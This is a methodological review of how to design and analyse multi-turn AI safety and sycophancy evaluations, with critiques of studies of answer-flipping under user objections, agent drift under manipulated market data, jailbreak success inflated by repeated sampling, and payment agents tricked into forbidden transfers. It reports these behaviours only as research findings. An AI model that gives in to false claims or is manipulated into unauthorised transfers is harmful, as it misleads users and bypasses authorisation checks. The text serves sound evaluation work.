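Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest pooled test in the audit, in *SycEval*. They put 1,000 questions about mathematics and medicine to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each question came with eight objections, four made after the model answered and four "preemptive", meaning the user disputed the answer before the model had given one. In both sets, the objections ranged from a bare "are you sure?" to a made-up citation. This produced 24,000 responses, of which they kept 15,345. They compared groups of responses with z-tests and chi-square tests, which assume that the responses are independent.

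Fanous and colleagues found that, on maths questions, models changed their answers after 61.75% of preemptive objections and 56.52% of the others. They report z = 5.87 for the difference, although their counts give about 5.1. The responses aren't independent, because up to 24 of them concern the same question, but this probably doesn't overturn the main result. If models readily change their answers to a particular question, both rates rise, and that part of the dependence cancels in the difference.

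The similarity among the four responses in a set doesn't cancel out. If the four were always identical and the two sets for a question were unrelated, the variance would be four times the pooled value and z would fall from 5.1 to about 2.6, which is still significant. The result would stop being significant only if the three models also tended to show the same difference on the same questions.

Fanous and colleagues also report that sycophancy persisted in 78.5% of cases, with a 95% interval of 77.2% to 79.8%. This interval is correct if the 3,836 sets of four responses are independent, since 1.96 × √(0.785 × 0.215/3,836) is 1.3 percentage points. A correlation of 0.3 between sets about the same question would increase the margin to about 1.8 points, a difference too small to matter much.

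A bigger problem is how Fanous and colleagues interpreted the 78.5% persistence rate. They tested it against 50%, but the agreement expected by chance depends on how common sycophancy is. For example, if 90% of responses were sycophantic, two unrelated responses would match 82% of the time. High persistence also means that responses to the same question resemble one another, which contradicts the other tests' assumption that responses are independent. Persistence may not reflect carry-over between turns, because lasting differences between questions would also produce it.

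The most serious problem is the wording of the objections. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a preemptive objection has to name an alternative answer, but the two weakest objections made after an answer don't. Comparing preemptive objections with later ones therefore mixes the effect of timing with the effect of naming an alternative.

To separate the two, Gupta and colleagues added a version in which the user names an answer after the model has replied. They drew 20 responses per question in each condition and compared conditions within questions, which respects the clustering. Naming an answer made models follow the user more often in all five tests, by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points. With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of them:

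| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting before the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The confound affects only the two weaker objections in SycEval, because the two stronger ones name an answer in both conditions. Gupta and colleagues also tested small open-weight models, and they don't claim to know how much of the original 5.23-point gap comes from naming an answer. SycEval's preemptive messages did change more answers, but its data can't show that timing was the reason.

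### Averaging over each conversation

The other study that passed the screen shows how simple a correction can be. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that recommend shares, using the recorded messages of ten users over 23 turns. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, went through every conversation twice, once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. At each turn, the study measured drift, the distance between the two lists of recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues averaged drift over each conversation and treated the user as the unit of analysis in every statistical test.

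Averaging thus reduced the 230 turns per model to ten observations. According to Schessl, the lag-1 autocorrelation of drift averaged only 0.099, though it reached 0.58, so persistence alone would have reduced the effective sample size only slightly. Averaging also accounts for lasting differences between users, which were large. Within every model, drift ranged from almost none for some users to severe for others.

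A study can use the right unit of analysis and still make the wrong comparison. Drift is a distance, so it can't be negative. If all ten users show any drift, however small, a one-sided signed-rank test against zero gives p = 1/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, which is the p-value Wu and colleagues report for several conditions.

A better baseline is the drift between two runs that both use correct data. For models accessed through an online service, whose output varies between runs, this was 0.174 to 0.230. Full manipulation produced 1.75 to 2.21 times as much drift, so its effect is clearly real. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, drift was 0.384 with full manipulation and 0.176 with misleading headlines alone. Given the reported ratios, Claude's baseline must be at least 0.384/2.21 = 0.174. By this measure, the effect of the headlines is hardly distinguishable from ordinary variation between runs, although Wu and colleagues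 call it significant and treat it as a realistic threat.

The headline safety figure also needs a baseline. Agents recommended shares that were too risky for the user in 65–93% of turns with manipulated data, but they also did so in 46–78% of turns with correct data, partly because there were only ten shares to choose from. *Sell Me This Stock*, the later version of the paper, adds an eighth model and gives a range of 65–99%, but its abstract omits the rate with correct data.

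### Unequal numbers of attempts

A conversation of ten turns gives a model ten chances to fail. Suppose a model fails on 3% of replies, regardless of what came before. The share of ten-turn conversations with at least one failure is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%, compared with 3% of single-turn tests. Comparing these two numbers would suggest that conversation makes the model much less safe, even though its failure rate per reply is the same in both.

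Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same mistake in research on how often attacks succeed. Huang and colleagues compared two methods and reported that one succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and the other on 31%. For the first method, they generated 392 replies to each prompt and judged the most promising one. For the second, they judged a single reply. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is poor evidence that the first method is better.

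An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much repetition alone can raise the success rate. They sent 160 prompts, with no attack method applied, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model. An earlier study had found a success rate of 31% with one try per prompt. With 50 tries per prompt and very random sampling, at least one try succeeded for 83% of prompts. The best of 17 attack methods in the earlier study, which also had about 50 tries, reached 88%. The 83% and 88% figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed, but most of the attack method's apparent advantage over a single try could come from the number of tries.

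The share of conversations with any failure is still a sensible estimand, since users hold long conversations. To find out whether the conversation itself adds risk, an evaluator can compare this share with how often any failure occurs in a set of separate single-turn tests of the same scenario, with one test per turn. The evaluator can also compare the failure rate at one chosen turn with the rate for the same message sent alone.

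Giving single-turn and multi-turn tests equal numbers of attempts doesn't make their rates comparable if the rates cover different questions. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses 1.2 million trials to study how models respond to false medical claims. In its single-turn trials, the user states the false claim in the opening question. In its multi-turn trials, the model answers first, and the study keeps only the trials in which that answer is correct.

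This selection alone can make conversations look safer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and accepts a false claim on 10% of the questions it knows and 50% of those it doesn't. Its single-turn rate is (8 + 10)/100 = 18%, but its multi-turn rate, which covers only the questions it knows, is 8/80 = 10%. The paper states that the two rates measure different things, so treating them as equivalent would be the reader's mistake. Running the single-turn test on only the questions the model had answered correctly would make the comparison fairer.

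The judge can also bias an otherwise fair comparison if it makes different errors on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of the replies from each correctly. It misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The same could happen when comparing single-turn and multi-turn tests if long transcripts change the judge's errors.

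### Results carried by a few sessions

An average over thousands of conversations can depend on a handful of them. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 messages and conversations from a public contest in which people tried to make a payment agent send money to the wrong recipient. Uchibeke's company makes the authorisation check that the benchmark tests, but the results for models without that check are useful here. Fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, received either the contestant's final message alone or the whole sequence of messages.

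At the three policy levels that permit some recipients and forbid others, the models made 140 forbidden transfers:

| | Final message only | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 39,324 | 37,518 |
| Forbidden transfers | 10 | 130 |
| From one group of 103 similar attempts | 1 | 111 |
| From all other attempts | 9 | 19 |

Overall, the multi-turn rate is about 14 times the single-turn rate, but it is only a little over twice the single-turn rate without the group of 103 attempts, which comes from just eight of the 790 contest sessions. Even if all the remaining evaluations were independent, a difference of 19 to 9 would have a p-value of about 0.06. The whole sequence also gives an agent several opportunities to make a transfer, which could explain part of any remaining difference.

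Uchibeke reports that one session supplied 67 of the 140 transfers and warns against treating the result as a general effect of multi-turn pressure. The study correctly resamples whole sessions for its confidence intervals, but about 37% of resamples would leave that session out. A confidence interval for the overall rate would therefore largely reflect how often that session is drawn. The counts by session, which Uchibeke also gives, are more informative than the interval alone.

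Clustering matters even when there are no failures. With the authorisation check in place, none of 69,297 evaluations led to a forbidden transfer. If the evaluations were independent, the 95% upper limit would be 0.0043% per evaluation. Counting the 790 sessions instead gives an upper limit of 3/790, or 0.38% per session. The session limit is the relevant one for new attackers, because replaying one person's messages on 14 models doesn't show what another person would try.

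### Turn number and content

Many scripts begin gently and become more forceful, so a rise in failures could come from the length of the conversation, the stronger messages or both. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* tests ten models in medical conversations with escalating objections and scores their resistance to the user's view at each turn. Because the objections get stronger as the conversation gets longer, the scores can show how models respond to the whole sequence but not how much of a change comes from the turn number.

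Suppose a model gives in to a mild objection 5% of the time at turn 2 and 6% at turn 8, and to a strong one 20% of the time at turn 2 and 24% at turn 8. If a script uses the mild objection at turn 2 and the strong one at turn 8, the rate rises from 5% to 24%. Using the strong objection at turn 2 instead would already raise it by 15 of those 19 percentage points. If every conversation follows this script, no regression can separate the effect of stronger wording from the effect of a later turn, because the data contain no strong objections at turn 2 and no mild ones at turn 8.

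A turn's content includes any formatting instructions as well as the argument. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about answer format from the objection to the opening question and changed its wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, this change made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. A difference between turns could therefore come from an instruction that the evaluator added only to make replies easier to score.

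*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) shows how to control for content, though it measures ability rather than safety. Laban and Hayashi split each of 600 tasks, such as maths problems and requests for code, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per turn. Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the original task in one message.

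Splitting a task also rewords it and might lose information. As a control, Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into a single message. Models then kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so these changes explain only a small part of the drop in multi-turn performance. Unequal attempts can't explain the drop, because the conversations ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, and the extra chances to succeed could only raise its score.

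The single-message control doesn't isolate the number of turns, though. In the conversations, models also had to respond before they had all the information, and their early answers stayed in the context. Another test gets closer to the effect of that history. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message. On four of the tasks, the average scores out of 100 were:

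| Model | All pieces in one message, no history | Pieces revealed one per turn | One per turn, then all repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The final user message contains the same information in the first and last columns, but the scores differ by 14 to 18 points. The earlier conversation must account for most of that gap. Repeating the information recovered about half of the original loss, which suggests that spreading it over several turns was also part of the problem.

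Laban and Hayashi then tested the same two models on 31 tasks, varying the number of pieces each task was divided into from one to eight. Reliability fell sharply with two pieces, and dividing the task further made little difference. A single coefficient for turn number would therefore describe this result badly.

Safety evaluators can use the same design, but if a script builds up to a harmful request, combining its messages into one reveals the purpose at once, and the model may refuse because of that. A lower failure rate in the single-message test would then show that the gradual approach hid the purpose, not that long conversations make the model more likely to fail. To test the effect of length separately, the evaluator can send the final request after the same number of harmless turns.

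## Which analysis fits which question, and how many conversations does it need?

An evaluator should choose the estimand first, because it determines the independent unit, the statistical model and the number of conversations. Reasonable defaults for six common estimands are:

| Estimand | Independent unit | Analysis | Main assumption | Check that could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per turn | Scenario | Average over turns, with standard errors clustered by scenario | Scenarios are independent of one another | Cluster by a larger group, such as topic or user, and see whether the standard error grows |
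| Any failure by turn T | Scenario | Share of conversations with a failure, or Kaplan–Meier if some end early | Conversations that end early are as risky as the rest | Compare the users, topics and borderline replies in the two groups |
| Timing of the first failure | Scenario | Hazard model with an intercept for each turn and a random effect for scenario | The random effect captures all lasting differences in risk | Compare how often two runs of a scenario both survive with the model's prediction |
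| Transition probabilities | Scenario | Regression on the previous speech act, bootstrapped by scenario | Only the previous act matters | Compare transitions after different two-act histories |
| Effect of an earlier turn | Original conversation | Average difference between forked copies | The copies differ only in whether the earlier reply failed | Reword the replacement reply and see whether the effect changes |
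| Difference between models | Scenario that both models face | Difference within each scenario, then the average | The simulated user and judge treat both models alike | Repeat part of the test with another simulator and with human labels |

The scenario is usually the independent unit because runs of one scenario share its difficulty. If each scenario runs only once, clustering by scenario is the same as clustering by conversation.

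### Dividing a budget between scenarios, runs and turns

Suppose the budget is 2,000 turns and, as in the running example, the failure rate is 10% and the ICC is 0.3. If every conversation uses a different scenario, the design effect gives these standard errors for the failure rate per turn:

| Design | Standard error | Transitions observed | Text the model reads, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 conversations of 1 turn | 0.7 points | 0 | 2,000 |
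| 200 conversations of 10 turns | 1.3 points | 1,800 | 11,000 |
| 20 conversations of 100 turns | 3.7 points | 1,980 | 101,000 |

The last column assumes the model rereads the whole history at every turn, which makes long conversations expensive unless the provider caches the text.

The first design is the most precise, but it measures only the failure rate at turn 1. It can't show whether a model gives in after long pressure, how often it recovers or how many conversations contain a failure. Those questions require many long conversations. The third design has only 20 observations of turn 100, so the standard error for the failure rate at that turn is 6.7 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 225 conversations.

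The comparison also assumes that turns 1 and 100 are as strongly correlated as neighbouring turns. If correlation instead fades with distance, from 0.6 between neighbouring turns to 0.6² between turns two apart and so on, 20 conversations of 100 turns give a standard error of only 1.3 points. A pilot should therefore include some conversations of the full planned length.

With several runs per scenario, the variance has three parts. Let a be the correlation between turns in different runs of the same scenario, and b the correlation between turns in the same conversation. For S scenarios, R runs of each and T turns per run, the variance of the failure rate is

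p(1 − p)/S × (a + (b − a)/R + (1 − b)/(R × T))

The terms in the brackets represent differences between scenarios, between runs of a scenario and between turns of a run. More turns per run shrink only the last term, more runs per scenario shrink the last two, and more scenarios shrink all three. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, 40 scenarios with five ten-turn runs each give the standard error of 1.86 points from earlier. Adding 2,000 turns lowers it to 1.82 by doubling the turns per run, to 1.69 by doubling the runs per scenario, or to 1.32 by doubling the scenarios.

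Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, derive the same rule for tasks and repeated runs. If tasks differ five times as much as runs of one task do, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. They recommend using every available task before adding runs.

This rule treats a new scenario as free. If writing a scenario costs as much as k runs, the best number of runs per scenario is the one that minimises variance multiplied by cost:

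R = √(k × ((b − a) + (1 − b)/T)/a)

In the example this is √(2.7k), or about five runs when a scenario costs as much as ten runs. The 40 scenarios with five runs each would then cost as much as 600 runs. The same budget would cover only 54 scenarios run once each, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

Repeated runs are also more useful when the goal is to estimate performance on a fixed set of tasks, because differences between tasks add no uncertainty once the evaluator has run them all. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between runs of the same coding task to calculate confidence intervals. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

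A pilot can provide rough values of a and b, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on it too heavily. For example, *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that giving more runs to the tasks that varied most in a small pilot can produce less precise estimates than giving every task the same number.

### When more scenarios stop helping

More scenarios can't remove uncertainty that comes from something all the scenarios share. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, an October 2026 study of agent leaderboards, examines this problem for scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. It defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. For n tasks and k scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

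M/(M + MT/n + MS/k + E/(nk))

where M is the variance between models, MT measures how much their relative performance changes from task to task, MS measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and E is the remaining variance. With unlimited tasks, this approaches M/(M + MS/k), which is still below 1 if the scaffold affects which model does better.

Across nine benchmarks, the estimated reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models, compared with 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

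These estimates are rough because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, a related measure, the agreement between rankings from two scaffolds, was estimated at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). The upper limit on reliability follows from the formula, but its value for a particular benchmark is uncertain.

Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. In the same study, the projected cost saving is up to 83% (from more than $47,000 to $8,144), but for a target reliability of only about 0.71. Matching the reliability of the full set would cost about $19,000.

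In a multi-turn evaluation, the simulated user can have the same effect as a scaffold. If the variance between models (M) equals the model-by-simulator interaction variance (MS), a ranking based on one simulator can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many scenarios it uses. The limit rises to 0.67 with two simulators and 0.83 with five.

The judge can be the limiting factor too. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 replies from a safety benchmark. Differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7%. Three judges are too few to estimate these shares precisely. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would nearly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Increasing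 this to five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### Calculating power

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for the number of observations per group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)² × design effect

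The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. To distinguish failure rates of 10% and 7% per turn with ten-turn conversations and an ICC of 0.3, the evaluator needs about 5,000 turns, or 500 conversations, per model. An ICC of 0.2 requires about 380 conversations per model and an ICC of 0.4 about 620, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation over a plausible range of ICCs.

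For the time to first failure, power depends mainly on the number of failures. Detecting a hazard ratio of 1.5 takes about 95 failures per model, by the corresponding formula. If 40% of conversations fail, reaching that number takes about 240 conversations per model, before any correction for shared scenarios.

These formulas don't account for carry-over or for two models facing the same scenarios. A simulation can include both:

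```
repeat 1,000 times:
    for each scenario:
        s = normal(0, sd_scenario)
        d = normal(effect, sd_effect)      # B minus A in this scenario
        for each model (side = -0.5 for A, +0.5 for B):
            for each run:
                c = normal(0, sd_conversation)
                failed_before = 0
                for turn = 1 to 10:
                    log_odds = b0 + b1*turn + s + c
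                               + d*side + carry*failed_before
                    fail = 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(-log_odds)), else 0
                    save fail
                    failed_before = fail
    fit the planned model to the saved data
    if p < 0.05: rejections = rejections + 1
power = rejections / 1,000
```

The evaluator adjusts the inputs until the simulated data resemble the pilot in failure rate, share of conversations with a failure, lag-1 autocorrelation and similarity between runs. The evaluator has to adjust the inputs together because increasing carry-over also raises the failure rate. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

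It's also worth running the simulation with `effect` set to zero. The planned analysis should then reject in about 5% of repetitions. If it rejects in 15%, its standard errors are too small, and adding conversations may not fix that.

### Comparing two models, from plan to report

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model, B, is safer than its current model, A, in ten-turn conversations. All the numbers in this example are made up.

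The company chooses as its primary estimand the difference in the share of conversations with any failure by turn 10, averaged over the kinds of scenario its users bring. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before running anything, and to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards or of how models tend to behave, but both rules make sense for those tests too.

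**Matched scenarios.** Both models face the same 120 scenarios, drawn at random from a larger list. Matching can greatly reduce the standard error of the difference between the models. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with a fine-tuned version of it on 104 booking tasks. The success rates were 53.4% and 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The difference of 9.3 points had a standard error of 1.1 points, whereas treating the results as independent would have given 4.8. Matching would usually help less with two unrelated models.

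**Repeated runs.** Each model runs each scenario three times, for 720 conversations in total. The company expects failures in 36% of A's conversations and 26% of B's. From a pilot, it estimates an ICC of 0.3 for this outcome between runs of the same scenario, and a correlation of 0.7 between the two models' underlying risks across scenarios. The variance of the average difference is then about (0.038 + 0.296/3)/120, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points and a power of 84%. If each model had its own 120 scenarios, the power would be 64%.

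Every conversation continues for ten turns, even after a failure, so that the company can also study recovery. The models and the simulated user don't know the limit.

**Stopping rule.** The company analyses the results once, after all 720 conversations. Testing for significance after each quarter of the data and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 13%. The plan also allows one retry after a technical error.

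For each scenario, the company subtracts A's share of failed conversations from B's. It then tests whether the average of the 120 differences is zero. Because the company planned only one comparison, it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, uncorrected tests of all six pairs among four equally good models found at least one false difference 19% of the time.

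As a sensitivity analysis, the company repeats the comparison for the first five turns. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) shortened eight-turn medical conversations by cutting off the later turns, which is valid because later turns can't affect earlier ones. Cutting works here because nobody in the conversation knew the turn limit. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) used new dialogues of four, six and eight turns and found success rates of 45.8%, 46.6% and 46.8%, so the turn limit hardly affected success on that test. The company also repeats a quarter of the scenarios with a second simulated user and has people label a sample of whole conversations.

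The report could then read:

> A failed at least once in 137 of 360 conversations (38.1%) and B in 105 of 360 (29.2%). The difference was 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.8, based on 120 scenarios). Six of B's conversations crashed twice without a recorded failure. Counting all six as failures would reduce the difference to 7.2 points.

The interval applies to similar scenarios in general. For these 120 scenarios alone, the expected standard error would be 2.9 points instead of 3.4. This distinction can change a conclusion. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not over the wider population of questions.

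### What to report

Schessl proposes a seven-item checklist for studies that correlate or regress turn-level scores:

1. State which unit the analysis treats as independent and what the association is supposed to estimate.
2. Report the lag-1 autocorrelation of every measurement and label, and how much of each one's variation lies between conversations.
3. Report the effective sample size from the two-series formula next to the number of turns.
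4. Use a conversation bootstrap, cluster-robust standard errors or a mixed model, and call any pooled test exploratory.
5. Correct for multiple tests after correcting for dependence, with enough resamples to reach the strictest threshold. For Schessl's 113 tests, that takes at least 4,520.
6. Report the share of pooled findings that the corrected analysis loses.
7. Check running totals and moving averages against an analysis of whole conversations, and consider using the change from one turn to the next if the question is about change.

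The third and sixth items are the least useful because of the limitations described earlier. A confidence interval from the conversation bootstrap is more informative than either.

A study of first failures should also report:

- the exact event and the score that triggers it, the unit of time and the turn limit
- the number of conversations at risk, failing and ending early at each turn, separately for each model
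- why conversations ended early, and how the result changes if all or none of them would have failed
- the judge's false-alarm rate per turn
- whether conversations continued after a failure and, if so, how often the model recovered.

A study of transitions should add:

- the table of counts behind the probabilities, with the number of conversations and users in each row
- whether "next" means the next message, the next reply or any reply within a window
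- how coders handled messages with several labels, and whether anyone deleted messages before counting
- a comparison of transitions after different two-act histories
- the baseline for any ratio, calculated within users or conversations where possible, and whether the ratio compares odds or probabilities.
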